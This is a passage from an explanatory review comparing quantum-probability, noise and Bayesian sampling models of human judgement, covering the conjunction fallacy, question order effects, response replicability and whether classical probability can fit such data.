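Costello and Watts assume that conjunctions and disjunctions have a slightly higher error rate than single events, d + Δd instead of d, because there is more to get wrong. This can make the average estimate for a conjunction higher than that for one of its parts. If "bank teller" has a true probability of 0.05 and the conjunction 0.04, with d = 0.1 and Δd = 0.05, the estimate for "bank teller" averages 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.14, and that for the conjunction averages 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15, or about 0.18. Even when the averages are in the right order, individual estimates vary around them, so some people will still commit the fallacy.

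In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (2018), Costello, Watts and Fisher looked for cases where this model and the quantum one make different predictions. They used expressions that always equal zero in classical probability. In the table, δ is the interference in the probability of A or B, and the quantum columns assume that people always consider the two events in the same order.

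| Expression | Quantum, A first | Quantum, B first | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. P(A) + P(not-A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | δ for A | About d + Δd |
| 2. P(B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A or B) | δ for B | 0 | About d + Δd |
| 3. P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) − P(A) | 0 | −δ for A | About d + Δd |
| 4. P(A and B) + P(not-A and B) − P(B) | −δ for B | 0 | About d + Δd |
| 5. P(A and B) + P(A and not-B) + P(not-A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | About 2(d + Δd) |
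| 6. Sum of all four conjunctions − 1 | 0 | 0 | About 2(d + Δd) |

In the noise model, every expression is positive. In the quantum model, expressions 1 and 3 must have opposite signs or both be zero, and the same is true of expressions 2 and 4.

The first two experiments are reanalyses of older data on judgements about Irish weather. In Experiment 1, 83 students in Dublin estimated how probable it was that a randomly chosen day would be cloudy, sleety, cloudy and sleety, and so on. Between 37 and 66 per cent of them committed the conjunction fallacy, depending on the pair. The fallacy ought to have been rare, because people in Ireland have plenty of experience of such combinations and the questions should therefore be compatible. The average estimates were 0.75 for "cloudy", 0.24 for "sleety" and 0.37 for "cloudy and sleety". The fallacy was more common when the average estimate for a conjunction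 was further above the average for its less likely part, with a correlation of 0.93.

Costello and colleagues checked for incompatibility by comparing students who thought A likelier with those who thought B likelier, since the two groups should consider the events in opposite orders. The groups' estimates of the conjunction differed reliably for only one of the 12 pairs, which also had the lowest rate of the fallacy. They concede that the check is indirect. The groups also have different beliefs about the weather, and the effects of the two differences could cancel out.

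Experiment 2 applied the first five expressions to nine pairs of weather events, using the estimates of 66 students. All 45 averages were positive, ranging from 0.11 to 0.67. Costello and colleagues take this to refute the quantum model even if the events are incompatible, because the averages never have opposite signs.

That argument depends on a fixed order of evaluation, which the 2011 model does not assume for events like these. If people start with the more likely part, they might start with A in "A and B" but with not-B in "A and not-B". In Miyadera and Phillips's example of statements with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.75, the 2011 rule gives 0.43, 0.34, 0 and 0.09 for the first four expressions, none of them negative. Experiment 2 therefore counts strongly against compatible questions and less clearly against incompatible ones. Expression 5 is the sum of expressions 1 and 3 whatever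 numbers people give, so the finding that it was about twice the others does not further support the noise model.

Experiment 3 avoids the problem of order. Nineteen students judged five pairs of future events in which the first would help to cause the second, such as a higher cigarette tax and a fall in smoking. In the 2011 model, people start with the cause, so the order is fixed for these pairs. All 30 averages were again positive. The probabilities of the four conjunctions in a pair should add up to 1, but the students' averages added up to between 1.60 and 1.88. The model also allows a conjunction to seem more probable than the effect but never more probable than the cause, yet the fallacy rate was 34 per cent relative to the cause and 30 per cent relative to the effect. The sample is tiny, but each student made 45 judgements and the totals are far from 1.

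In Experiment 4, Americans recruited online ranked statements instead of giving numbers. In one scenario, the cause was that Jerry, a 60-year-old electrician, recently won 10 million dollars in the lottery, and the effect was that he will retire within five years. The 85 of 100 participants who passed an attention check ranked the conjunction above the cause in 18 per cent of cases and above the effect in 13 per cent. In cases where the participant saw a strong causal link, both figures were 17 per cent. These rates are low enough that careless ranking could explain much of them, and the quantum model allows for occasional mistakes. But under that model, interference should have added further errors for the effect, and overall no such increase appeared.

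Costello and colleagues have thus found a weakness in the causal version of the 2011 model. It is less certain that noise is the right replacement. In Experiment 2, expressions 1 to 4 averaged about 0.25, which they call an unreasonably high error rate, since earlier fits suggested about 0.1. They note that the values are skewed, with 0.1 the most common. However, the formula predicts averages, and skew does not change those predictions. When they simulated people with more moderate noise, the average was 0.19.

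The problem is worse in Experiment 3, where the estimates for the four conjunctions total 1.88, which implies an error rate of 0.44. At that rate, the average estimate for any conjunction would lie between 0.44 and 0.56, whatever its true probability. It is hard to believe that students' memories are so close to random, so students seem to overestimate conjunctions for some additional reason.

The noise model also treats every estimate as a sample independent of earlier judgements, so it does not account for question order effects. Costello and colleagues suggest that recently used memories might enter the next sample, but leave this extension for future work.

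### Adding sampling to quantum probabilities

People's judgements are noisy, so a quantum model could include noise too. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues proposed such a model in a short conference paper, *Quantum Sequential Sampler*. The full version appeared in 2025 with a much larger experiment.

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked people online how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states. Each participant saw one set of three states, such as Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and made 78 judgements about single results, conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities. After exclusions, 1,162 participants remained.

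Participants rated 59 per cent of the conjunctions above at least one of the parts. Of these fallacies, 62 per cent were double, meaning that the conjunction was rated above both parts, which the 2011 model rules out. The noise model allows some double fallacies, although Huang and colleagues say it rules them out. In the numerical example above, if the second description also had a true probability of 0.05, the estimates for both parts would average 0.14, below the conjunction's 0.18. The noise model has more trouble explaining double fallacies when the parts have probabilities near 0.5.

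An even simpler rule failed. The probability that Biden wins Ohio and the probability that Trump wins it should add up to no more than 1, but people's estimates tended to exceed that. Counting conjunctions and other compound events as well, 72 per cent of the sums that should have been 1 were larger. Noise of Costello and Watts's kind cannot explain this, because it cancels:

(1 − 2d)P + d + (1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d = 1.

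The quantum probabilities of two opposite answers also add up to 1. Another result fits the noise model better. The model predicts that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) will average close to zero because the errors nearly cancel, and in these data it did.

Reversing the order of the states, as in "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" and "Biden wins Michigan and Ohio", barely changed the ratings. This agrees with the 2011 assumption that people consider the more likely event first, whatever the order of the wording, but a classical model would also predict similar ratings.

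Huang and colleagues' main competitor is the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020. In this model a person draws N mental samples, of which S favour the event, and then moderates the result with a prior expectation of strength β. The estimate is

(S + β)/(N + 2β).

People draw fewer samples for conjunctions, so the prior has more influence on those estimates. If β is 1 and a person draws 10 samples for "bank teller" and 5 for the conjunction, true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.08 give average estimates of (1 + 1)/12 = 0.17 for "bank teller" and (0.4 + 1)/7 = 0.20 for the conjunction. The fallacy again comes from assuming that conjunctions are harder.

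The Quantum Sequential Sampler first uses the quantum rules to assign each event a subjective probability. The rules can depart from classical ones to a degree that varies continuously from person to person, and they are classical when the questions are compatible. A Markov process then turns the subjective probability into a rating. It starts with a symmetric distribution over possible ratings, which changes step by step as the person samples evidence. Unlike the Bayesian Sampler, the model does not fix the number of samples in advance, so it could in principle predict how long people take to answer.

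Huang and Busemeyer compared all three models on the largest set of probability judgements so far. The Quantum Sequential Sampler did better than both rivals on sums of judged probabilities that should equal 1, and it gave the best account of individual differences. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers, make fewer errors in probability. Huang and Busemeyer also identified limitations of their own model.

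The 2025 comparison tested a modified version of the Bayesian Sampler, which complicates the verdict on that model. When N is small, the original model allows only a handful of ratings and gives all others a probability of zero. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this partly by assuming that people round their answers. To fit the model to ratings on a continuous slider, Huang and colleagues made a different, sensible change, assuming that people report a random draw from their updated beliefs rather than the average.

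### Flexibility or structure

Each of these models makes a special assumption about conjunctions. The quantum model makes the two questions incompatible, the noise model adds Δd, and the Bayesian Sampler uses a smaller sample. These assumptions let each model produce the conjunction fallacy, so the fallacy is weak evidence for any of them. Predictions that don't depend on the modeller's choices provide better evidence.

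The quantum model has a poor record of predicting conjunction judgements. It rules out double fallacies, which were common in the election study. When one event causes the other, it rules out fallacies relative to the cause, but Costello and colleagues found as many of these as fallacies relative to the effect. The QQ equality failed in the larger of the two Linda tasks. The model has done best where Busemeyer and colleagues could choose the state, the rotation and the compatible pairs after seeing the results. The main exception is that it predicts the effect of judging "bank teller" first, though this effect has other possible explanations.

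The success of the Quantum Sequential Sampler does not establish that quantum structure explains conjunction judgements, because the model also includes a response process. Quantum probabilities alone cannot put a conjunction above both its parts or make Biden's and Trump's chances of winning add up to more than 1, so the response process must produce both effects. The quantum part might still explain the single fallacies, which made up 23 per cent of all conjunctions in the election study, but the response process could perhaps produce many of those too. So far, the model's flexibility seems to explain more of its fit to conjunctions than its quantum structure does.

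The best way to isolate the contribution of the quantum part would be to compare the sampler with a version in which all questions are compatible and the response process is the same. The noise model and the Bayesian Sampler differ from the sampler in both their probabilities and their response process, so either or both differences could explain a better fit.

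## Repeated questions and the limits of projective measurement

In the projection model, order effects arise because each answer changes the person's state. Suppose an interviewer asks whether Al Gore is honest, then whether Bill Clinton is, and then asks about Gore again. Most people would presumably repeat their first answer about Gore. But in the model, answering the Clinton question moves the state away from that answer, so some people should contradict themselves. In the textbook example, where the lines for the two men are 45° apart, half of all respondents would.

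Khrennikov, Basieva and two colleagues, including Busemeyer, made this into a general objection in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014). They expect a large class of questions to show response replicability, meaning that people give the same answer when they hear a question again, whether immediately (A-A) or after another question (A-B-A). They don't expect this of every question, since someone who wants a chocolate bar may no longer want it after answering "Do you want to lose weight?". But they think it would be "amazing" if the questions about Clinton and Gore were not replicable, although they know of no systematic study.

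To repeat an answer reliably, people must also recognise the question. Khrennikov and colleagues contrast polls with a 1962 experiment in which 24 observers judged which of two patches of light was slightly brighter. When the left patch was brighter, the observers said "left" on 65 per cent of trials. When the same pair reappeared straight after a "left" answer, they said "left" again on 73 per cent. They could not tell that the pair was the same, so they could not rely on their earlier answer.

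### Why projections cannot produce both effects

Let P be the projection for "yes" to A, Q the projection for "yes" to B, and ψ the initial state. After "yes" to A and then "yes" to B, the state is QPψ, rescaled to length 1. Another "yes" to A is certain only if this vector already lies in P's subspace, so

PQPψ = QPψ.

People do not all start in exactly the same state, so Khrennikov and colleagues assume that the equation also holds for every state close to ψ. The differences between these states point in every direction, and two operators that agree in every direction are equal. Hence

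PQP = QP.

The left-hand side is a symmetric operator, so QP must be symmetric too. Transposing QP reverses its factors, which gives QP = PQ. The projections therefore commute and produce no order effect.

Ozawa and Khrennikov later proved a stronger version that needs only one state. A short argument shows why. If A-B-A replicability holds, QPψ lies in both subspaces, and so in their intersection. Neither projection changes the part of ψ in the intersection, so QPψ must be that part. If B-A-B replicability also holds, the same is true of PQψ. The two vectors are therefore equal, and "yes" to both questions is equally probable in either order. The same argument works for the other pairs of answers.

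Both proofs assume that people always repeat their answers, but a large order effect is possible even if a very small share of people do not. Suppose the lines for A and B are 5° apart in a plane. A person asked A, B and then A again reverses the first answer to A with probability 2 × cos²5° × sin²5° = 0.015. If the state is 45° from B's line and 50° from A's, the probability of "yes" to A is 0.41 when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second. An order effect of nine percentage points therefore requires only 1.5 per cent of people to contradict themselves, though doubling the effect would roughly quadruple that percentage.

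This plane alone does not fit the Clinton-Gore poll, because it makes nearly everyone give the same answer about both men, but a mixture of two groups does. For 78 per cent of people, the lines for trusting Clinton and trusting Gore are about 6° apart. For the other 22 per cent, the line for trusting Clinton is about 6° from the line for *not* trusting Gore. With suitable states, this model reproduces all eight proportions to within about 0.003, and only 2 per cent of people would reverse their answer to a repeated question. The objection is therefore strong if everyone repeats their first answer, but much weaker if a few people in a hundred change their minds.

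Khrennikov and colleagues also considered POVMs. Each answer then has an effect E = M†M, where M† is the complex-conjugate transpose of M. In the standard update, the answer changes ψ to Mψ, rescaled. If people always give the same answer when asked again immediately, M must send every vector into the subspace on which E has eigenvalue 1. But M and E map onto subspaces of the same dimension, so E has no other nonzero eigenvalue and must be a projection.

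M could still rotate the state within that subspace. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) cites a 2015 proof by Irina Basieva and Khrennikov that also covers this case. The proof shows that order effects and replicability cannot occur together if a single operator describes the change of state for each answer.

Respondents may repeat an answer because they remember it and do not want to contradict themselves. Khrennikov and colleagues accept this possibility but do not think it solves the theory's problem. They ask why memory would not also interfere where quantum models succeed, and why not explain order effects in ordinary psychological terms too. They add that other models share the problem. In traditional random utility theories, for example, people base each choice on a fresh random sample, so a repeated question should often get a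 new answer. Experimenters who test those theories insert filler questions to make people forget their earlier choices.

### An experiment with repeated ratings

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the prediction on 325 people recruited online. They used 12 pairs of issues that had shown order effects in earlier research, such as approval of President Obama and satisfaction with the state of the country. Participants rated issue A, then issue B, then A again on a slider from 0 to 100. To discourage them from remembering their ratings, the experimenters gave them a three-digit number to memorise with each of the first two questions and asked for both numbers before the final question. They also reworded the final question to begin "Now given that you have just thought about" the other issue and to ask what people thought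 "AT THIS MOMENT".

Participants did change their ratings of A when asked again. For each participant, Busemeyer and Wang calculated the standard deviation, over the 12 issues, of the change from the first rating to the second. It averaged about 10 points, and was below 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and above 15 for another quarter.

For the main test, Busemeyer and Wang used their earlier quantum model of rating scales, which has 99 levels of belief. It predicts that the more weakly the ratings of A and B correlate, the more weakly the two ratings of A will correlate. For each of the 12 pairs, they calculated the squared A-B correlation and the squared A-A correlation across participants. Over the 12 pairs, these two quantities correlated positively (0.86), as the model predicts. In 10 of the pairs, the rating of B also correlated more strongly with the second rating of A than with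 the first, so people seem to have moved their ratings of A towards their ratings of B.

Ordinary response noise could produce part of this pattern. Psychologists often treat a rating as a stable opinion plus random error. Suppose that people's true opinions on A and B correlate at 0.8. If opinion accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in each set of ratings, the squared correlation is 0.90 between two ratings of A and 0.58 between ratings of A and B. If it accounts for only 80 per cent, the figures are 0.64 and 0.41. Both correlations are lower for issues that people rate less precisely, even though answering B does not change their opinion on A. Busemeyer and Wang object that the error model predicts nothing about B, and noise alone would indeed not move ratings of A towards B.

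However, both findings can be explained simply by people moving their second rating of A towards their rating of B. Suppose that everyone's second rating of A lies 30 per cent of the way from their first rating to their rating of B, and that the ratings of A and B are equally spread out. The squared A-A correlation is then 0.98 if A and B correlate at 0.9, and 0.88 if they correlate at 0.3. Busemeyer and Wang themselves compare their model to anchoring and adjustment. Such a shift would be unsurprising, since participants were told in the last question to take B into account.

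The missing control condition, in which people rate A twice with nothing in between (A-A), matters more. The projection model predicts that both ratings will be exactly the same, whereas the error model predicts some variation. Busemeyer and Wang recognise this contrast, but they left the A-A condition out because the shorter interval would make it easier for people to copy their first rating. That is a reasonable concern, but a neutral question in place of B would have kept the interval the same. All 12 of their pairs had shown order effects, so the experiment contained no compatible question for comparison.

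It is also unclear how far the findings on ratings apply to yes-no answers, which were the subject of the original objection. Someone who moves from 62 to 70 is still on the same side of the midpoint. In Busemeyer and Wang's model, only 10 per cent of people cross the midpoint, even with the largest difference between A and B that they allow. The prediction also covers only people who judge A afresh, so those who repeat their first answer do not count against it. The experiment shows that people will revise a rating when a researcher invites them to reconsider, but not that they would do so in an ordinary poll. In a 2025 review, Fuyama and colleagues knew of no other A-B-A experiment and described the interpretation of this one as hotly debated.

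### Separating the answer from the change of state

The impossibility proofs depend on a tight connection between the probability of an answer and the state that follows it. In 1970 the mathematicians E. B. Davies and J. T. Lewis introduced a more general description of measurement, the instrument, which loosens this connection. An instrument assigns to each answer x a map I(x) that acts on density operators. The probability of the answer is Tr(I(x)ρ), and the new state is I(x)ρ divided by that probability. The Lüders rule is the special case I(x)ρ = PρP. Other instruments give the same probabilities but produce different states.

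Ozawa and Khrennikov used this freedom to combine order effects with replicability. In their 2019 model, a person has a yes-or-no opinion on A and another on B. The four combinations of opinions are perpendicular axes, so the two questions commute. A person who hears question A

1. reports their opinion on A,
2. keeps that opinion, and
3. adopts the opposite opinion on B.

Question B works the same way with the roles exchanged. Suppose someone starts with "yes" on both. If A comes first, they say "yes" to A and their opinion on B becomes "no". They then say "no" to B, which changes nothing because the opinions are already opposite, so they say "yes" when asked A again. If B comes first, they say "yes" to B and "no" to A. Each answer is repeatable, but which question gets the "yes" depends on the order.

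The earlier proofs do not rule out the model because it merges states. After answering "yes" to A, people who began in the state "yes, yes" and people who began in the state "yes, no" are all in the state "yes, no". A single operator M with M†M = P could not do this, because it preserves lengths and angles within P's subspace and so keeps perpendicular states perpendicular. An instrument can, because it can add together the results of several operators.

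This version is plainly unrealistic as psychology, since everyone's second answer is the opposite of their first. Ozawa and Khrennikov published a richer model in 2021, and *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step. The model has three types of people. The first type reports both opinions and never changes them. For the second type, as in the 2019 model, answering one question sets the opinion on the other to disagree with that answer. For the third type, it sets the other opinion to agree. With two possible opinions on each question and three types, there are 12 starting states.

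People who adjust their two opinions so that they conflict always give different answers to the two questions, and people who adjust them to agree always give matching answers. People who never adjust their opinions give the same pair of answers in either order. The share of people who give different answers is therefore the same whichever question comes first, which is the QQ equality.

The model also fits the Clinton-Gore poll. Suppose that 90.5 per cent of people never change their opinions, 7.4 per cent trust only Gore at first and make their opinions agree, and 2.1 per cent trust both men and make their opinions disagree. The 7.4 per cent say "no" to both questions when Clinton comes first and "yes" to both when Gore does, which accounts for nearly all of the shift in matching answers. If the majority's opinions are chosen to fit, all eight of the model's proportions are within about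 0.002 of the poll's. But the same method can fit any two sets of answers that satisfy the QQ equality, so for a single pair of questions the model predicts only the equality.

Replicability leaves few alternatives to Ozawa and Khrennikov's three types, although the types may look chosen to produce the QQ equality. Suppose that answering A would change a person's opinion on B. Then answering B must change their opinion on A. Otherwise, in the order B, A, B, this person would report an opinion on B, change it by answering A, and contradict themselves when asked B again. So a person's pair of opinions either stays the same whichever question comes first or changes whichever question comes first. If it changes, someone whose opinions match gives different answers in both orders, and someone whose opinions differ gives matching answers in both. Whether or not it changes, each person's answers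 match in both orders or in neither, so the QQ equality holds.

This argument assumes that a person's state consists only of two opinions and a fixed type. If the state also includes a record of earlier answers, instruments that combine order effects with replicability can still violate the equality. For example, a person could give B the same answer as A when A comes first, give A a different answer from B when B comes first, and then repeat both answers from memory.

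### What the instrument model gives up

In the projection model, the subspace for an answer determines both the answer's probability and the state that follows. With instruments, the question no longer determines how the state changes, so a modeller has to specify the change separately and find a psychological reason for it. Ozawa and Khrennikov's types describe how people revise their opinions, but the model does not explain why a person belongs to one type rather than another.

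Wang and Busemeyer attribute order effects to incompatible questions, on which a person cannot hold two definite opinions at once. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model, the questions are compatible, everyone starts with a definite opinion on each, and order effects arise because the changes that the answers cause do not commute. Fuyama and colleagues consider this kind of non-commutativity more important for psychology than incompatibility between questions. They speculate that judgements involving consciousness and short-term memory are measurements that give sharp, repeatable answers without projecting the state, and that projections may describe simpler mental processes.

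Such measurements are unusual in physics, so the success of projections there provides little support for using the new class in psychology. The model also makes little use of its vector space. As Busemeyer and colleagues point out, its operators only exchange one basis state for another and never create a superposition. The model can therefore also be read as a classical one, and Tull and Ozawa note that simple deterministic classical instruments produce all of these effects together.

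### Adding a memory of earlier answers

Busemeyer and colleagues propose another model in which the questions are still incompatible. As in Wang and Busemeyer's work, a person's beliefs are a vector in a plane, with one pair of axes for question A and another for question B. The person also has a separate memory for each question, which can hold "yes", "no" or "not yet answered". The first time a question is asked, the answer comes from projecting the belief vector and is stored in memory. If the question is asked again, the person repeats the stored answer. Projection produces the order effects and the QQ equality, and memory produces replicability.

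In this model, people may repeat an answer they have come to doubt. In the textbook example, someone who has said "yes" about Gore and then answered the question about Clinton would have only a 0.5 probability of saying "yes" about Gore again if they answered afresh, but they repeat "yes" because they remember their first answer. Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between memory and belief. An experimenter could look for it by asking people how confident they are each time they answer.

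Their article also covers an earlier model of Busemeyer's in which some respondents copy their first answer when a question is repeated and others judge afresh. Of the three models in the article, only this one allows the changes that Busemeyer and Wang observed in 2017. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) instead proposes a model that gives up the Hilbert-space rules. Its measurements evolve with the answers already given, which allows full or partial replicability alongside order effects.

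The memory model partly answers the challenge from 2014, because it specifies that memory determines the answer only when a question recurs. But adding the same memory to almost any theory of order effects, quantum or classical, would make that theory predict replicable answers too, so replicability no longer tests the projections.

More data are urgently needed. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the evidence that people repeat an answer even immediately as "very scant", and they call for more research on the A-B-A design, in which people answer one question, then another, then the first again. A clearer experiment would use yes-no questions, keep the wording the same, and put an incompatible question in the middle for some people and a neutral one for others. The projection model without memory predicts more reversals after the incompatible question. The difference could be as small as the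 2 per cent calculated for the Clinton-Gore poll. If 3 per cent of people reversed their answers through carelessness after a neutral question, an experimenter would need about 1,500 people in each condition for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small.

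## Whether the data rule out classical probability

A classical model can produce order effects, replicable answers and the QQ equality together, so the experiments cannot have ruled out all of classical probability. Researchers in this field use "classical" in two senses, and what the experiments do rule out depends on the sense.

A model is classical in the narrow sense if one joint distribution covers all the questions and answering them does not change that distribution. A person's state may make an answer certain or only probable, but answering does not change the state. Tull and Ozawa call such models Bayesian. A model is classical in the wide sense if the person is always in one definite state, and both the answer and the person's next state follow ordinary probabilities.

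### Tests of the narrow sense

In *Operational Noncommutativity in Sequential Metacognitive Judgments*, Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez (2026) split the narrow sense into two assumptions, that everyone has a definite answer ready for each question and that answering one question does not change the answers to the others. Together, these assumptions imply two tests. First, the average response to the second question must not depend on which question came before it. Second, if people answer three yes-no questions A, B and C in pairs, the share whose answers to A and C differ cannot exceed the share whose answers to A and B differ plus the share whose answers to B and C differ, because anyone who answers A and C differently must also answer B differently from one of them.

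Torres Alegre and Mora Jiménez propose these tests for judgements about one's own thinking, such as confidence in a decision and the likelihood of having made an error. They say that a failure would show "genuine" non-commutativity, which overstates what it would show. In their worked example, the person's state is a point on a sphere, and each judgement turns the point by 60° about a different axis. One judgement has the value 0.39 after the first of the others and 0.89 after the second. But a point moving around a sphere is a classical system in the wide sense, so "genuine" means only that making one judgement alters the next.

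The same holds for an inequality whose violation Harald Atmanspacher and Thomas Filk proposed in 2010 as a sign of quantum processes in perception. An experimenter asks one question at two of three times. Under classical probability in the narrow sense, the chance that the answer changes between the first and last times cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the two shorter intervals. If a state vector turns through 30° in each short interval, the chance of a change is 0.25 over each of them and 0.75 over the long one, which breaks the inequality. However, a person who sticks to an answer for a while and then drifts away from it would behave in the same way. A classical model can produce this behaviour from only a record of the last answer and the time since the person gave it.

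### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa prove that classical probability in the wide sense excludes almost no data. Their theorem requires only that people's answers to the early questions in a sequence not depend on which questions come later. An experiment should satisfy this condition if participants don't know what is coming, and it holds automatically when the data consist only of two questions in both orders. Every quantum instrument model also satisfies it. When the condition holds, some classical Markov model reproduces all the proportions exactly. A classical model can therefore fit any sequence of answers that a quantum model can fit.

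In this construction, a person's state is the list of questions and answers so far. The chance of each answer to the next question is the share of people with the same list who gave that answer, and the question and answer are then added to the list. Multiplying these chances along a sequence of answers gives the observed proportion of people who gave that sequence, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it.

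For two yes-no questions, three states are enough: "blank", "yes" and "no". The state does not have to record which question came first, because when the second question is asked, the first must have been the other one. The table gives the chance of a "yes" in each state, calculated from the Clinton-Gore poll.

| Present state | Asked about Clinton | Asked about Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.53 | 0.76 |
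| Yes | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.11 | 0.38 |

If the Clinton question comes first, a respondent says "yes" with probability 0.53 and moves to the state "yes". The respondent then says "yes" to the Gore question with probability 0.92, so the probability of trusting both men is 0.49, as Gallup found. The same method gives the other seven proportions.

A three-state model is also consistent with the experiment on faces. When students did not first class narrow faces as "good" or "bad", they attacked at a rate of 0.69, which is too high to be an average of the rates after "good" and after "bad". The model does not require the rate to be an average, because a student who has not classed the face is in a third state, separate from the states that follow "good" and "bad".

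If an interviewer asked about Clinton twice in a row, a quarter of the people who first said "yes" would change their answer under the three-state model, because it treats the first answer as if it had been about Gore. Tull and Ozawa fix this with nine states, each recording "yes", "no" or "not yet asked" for both questions, so that people repeat every answer they have given. The nine-state model still fits any proportions of answers in the two question orders, including those from the baseball poll that violates the QQ equality.

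### Twelve states and fixed rules

Those models use chance at every step. *Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2020), the preprint of their 2021 model with three types of people, uses fixed rules. The only uncertainty is which of twelve states a person starts in (four pairs of opinions for each type). The table shows whom people of each type say they trust. The result before the slash is for when they are asked about Clinton first, and the result after it is for when they are asked about Gore first.

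| Trusts at the start | Keeps the other opinion | Makes it differ | Makes it agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both / both | Only Clinton / only Gore | Both / both |
| Only Clinton | Only Clinton / only Clinton | Only Clinton / only Clinton | Both / neither |
| Only Gore | Only Gore / only Gore | Only Gore / only Gore | Neither / both |
| Neither | Neither / neither | Only Gore / only Clinton | Neither / neither |

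Question order matters in only four of the twelve cells. The model still satisfies the QQ equality, and people in it give the same answer when a question is repeated. Tull and Ozawa report that the model fits the Clinton-Gore poll with an error of 0.75 per cent when the shares of people in the twelve states are chosen suitably.

Ozawa and Khrennikov present this as a quantum model but say they are not trying to compare quantum with classical probability. They see an advantage in the quantum formalism because its linear state space reduces the work to simple algebra with matrices and vectors. Tull and Ozawa point out that the same model is a deterministic classical one.

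The poll alone cannot recover the "genuine" distribution of opinions, though Ozawa and Khrennikov also say that the model corrects for the order effect and does so. Suppose we move equal shares of people out of "both, keeps" and "neither, keeps" and into the two cells where people with different opinions make them agree. The poll's eight proportions stay the same, but fewer people now trust both men at the start. Adjustments of this kind can put the share who initially trusted both anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.53.

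### Storing the data or explaining them

Tull and Ozawa concede that the models from their theorem essentially encode the data. The three-state model has six adjustable numbers, and the poll has six independent proportions. A model like this predicts nothing about a new question or a new sample. It shows that the data are compatible with classical probability, but it does not explain them. Any case for quantum models has to rest on economy and prediction.

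An experiment with many questions could show whether a projection model can fit the data with relatively few adjustable numbers. Suppose researchers asked every pair of ten yes-no questions in both orders. This would give 190 independent proportions, ten for the first answers and 180 for the answers that follow them, and a model that stored the data would need all 190. A projection model in four real dimensions, with a plane for each answer, has 37 adjustable numbers: four for each question and three for the state, minus six because rotating the planes and the state together doesn't change the predictions. Fitting 190 proportions with 37 numbers would be impressive, whatever classical models could do in principle. But the surveys behind the QQ equality each contain only one pair of questions, so they can provide little evidence of this kind.

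New samples would test how well the models predict. The September 1997 poll found Gore more trusted than Clinton, but *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) reports that Gallup had Clinton ahead by 56 to 47 per cent on 3 October and by 62 to 53 on 30 October. It interprets this as a sign that the answers were largely random, and adds that the QQ equality can hold without quantum notions. The reversal could also be used to test a projection model. In such a model, news should change people's state but leave the angles between the questions much the same, so angles estimated in September should help to predict order effects in October, whereas the three-state model would need new parameter values.

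Quantum models that represent answers by single lines make predictions that data could prove wrong. In the experiment on faces, for example, they require the chances of attacking after "good" and after "bad" to add up to 1. The observed chances add up to 1.04 for the narrow faces and 0.87 for the wide ones, and Tull and Ozawa conclude that a model of this kind cannot fit the wide faces. The stored-data model cannot fail in this way, so its success is only weak evidence for it.

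One could also save the usual argument for quantum models by restricting what counts as a model. Most comparisons in the field allow only models in which the probabilities of the answers determine how the state changes. Under this restriction, a classical state never changes, while a quantum state changes by the Lüders rule or its counterpart for POVMs. The restriction is useful because it leaves fewer parameters to adjust, but it is hardly even-handed, since it allows a question to change a quantum state but not a classical one. It also rules out the quantum models themselves if people show order effects and always give the same answer when a question is repeated.

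Some researchers instead look for ways to reduce computation. *Bayes or Heisenberg* (Tresp, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantum-style update that is mathematically the same as Bayesian updating in a hidden Markov model. When the system may consider only a limited set of known symbols, the two updates differ, and only the quantum-style calculation stays manageable. However, the paper reaches this result by replacing the quantum state with ordinary probabilities, so it is an argument for a quantum-inspired method of calculation rather than for quantum probability.

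### Labelling answers by context

Ehtibar Dzhafarov, a mathematical psychologist, defends classical probability in another way. *The Quantum Rashomon Effect as a Failure of Gluing* (Ghose, 2025) explains that his approach, Contextuality-by-Default, treats answers to the same question in different contexts as different random variables. The Clinton-Gore poll then has four variables: Clinton asked first, Clinton asked second, Gore asked first and Gore asked second. No respondent supplies more than two of them, so the data don't restrict how the two halves of the poll are related. Treating the halves as independent therefore always gives a joint distribution of all four variables. The same method works for any experiment, so no data can contradict Kolmogorov's theory once every variable is labelled with its context.

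This makes classical probability safe by making it empty, and Dzhafarov accordingly asks a further question. If an answer's probability changes between contexts, the context has influenced it directly. Can a single joint distribution make the two versions of each answer agree as often as their different probabilities allow? If it cannot, the data show contextuality in a strict sense, beyond any direct influence. (This concerns how answers fit together across contexts, whereas the noncontextuality in Gleason's theorem concerns the probability of each answer by itself.)

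The poll passes this test easily. Clinton's share of "yes" differs by 5 points between the orders and Gore's by 9.5, so the two versions can agree for at most about 95 per cent of people on Clinton and 90 per cent on Gore. Suppose that asking about Gore first would change the answers of only three groups. About 1.9 per cent of people would move from trusting only Clinton to trusting both, 2.2 per cent from trusting neither to trusting only Gore, and 5.3 per cent from trusting neither to trusting both. These changes reproduce both halves of the poll and reach both maximum rates of agreement, so direct influence, always towards "yes", accounts for the whole result.

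The result holds generally for pairs of yes-no questions. For strict contextuality, reversing the question order would have to change the share of people who answer the two questions differently by more than the sum of the changes in each question's share of "yes" answers. The QQ equality implies that the share who answer differently does not change. So no survey that satisfies the equality, which some researchers regard as the signature of quantum judgement, is contextual in Dzhafarov's strict sense. The baseball poll violates the equality but is not contextual either, because its share of different answers changes by 15 points and its shares of "yes" change by 25 in total.

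### What a Bell test would require

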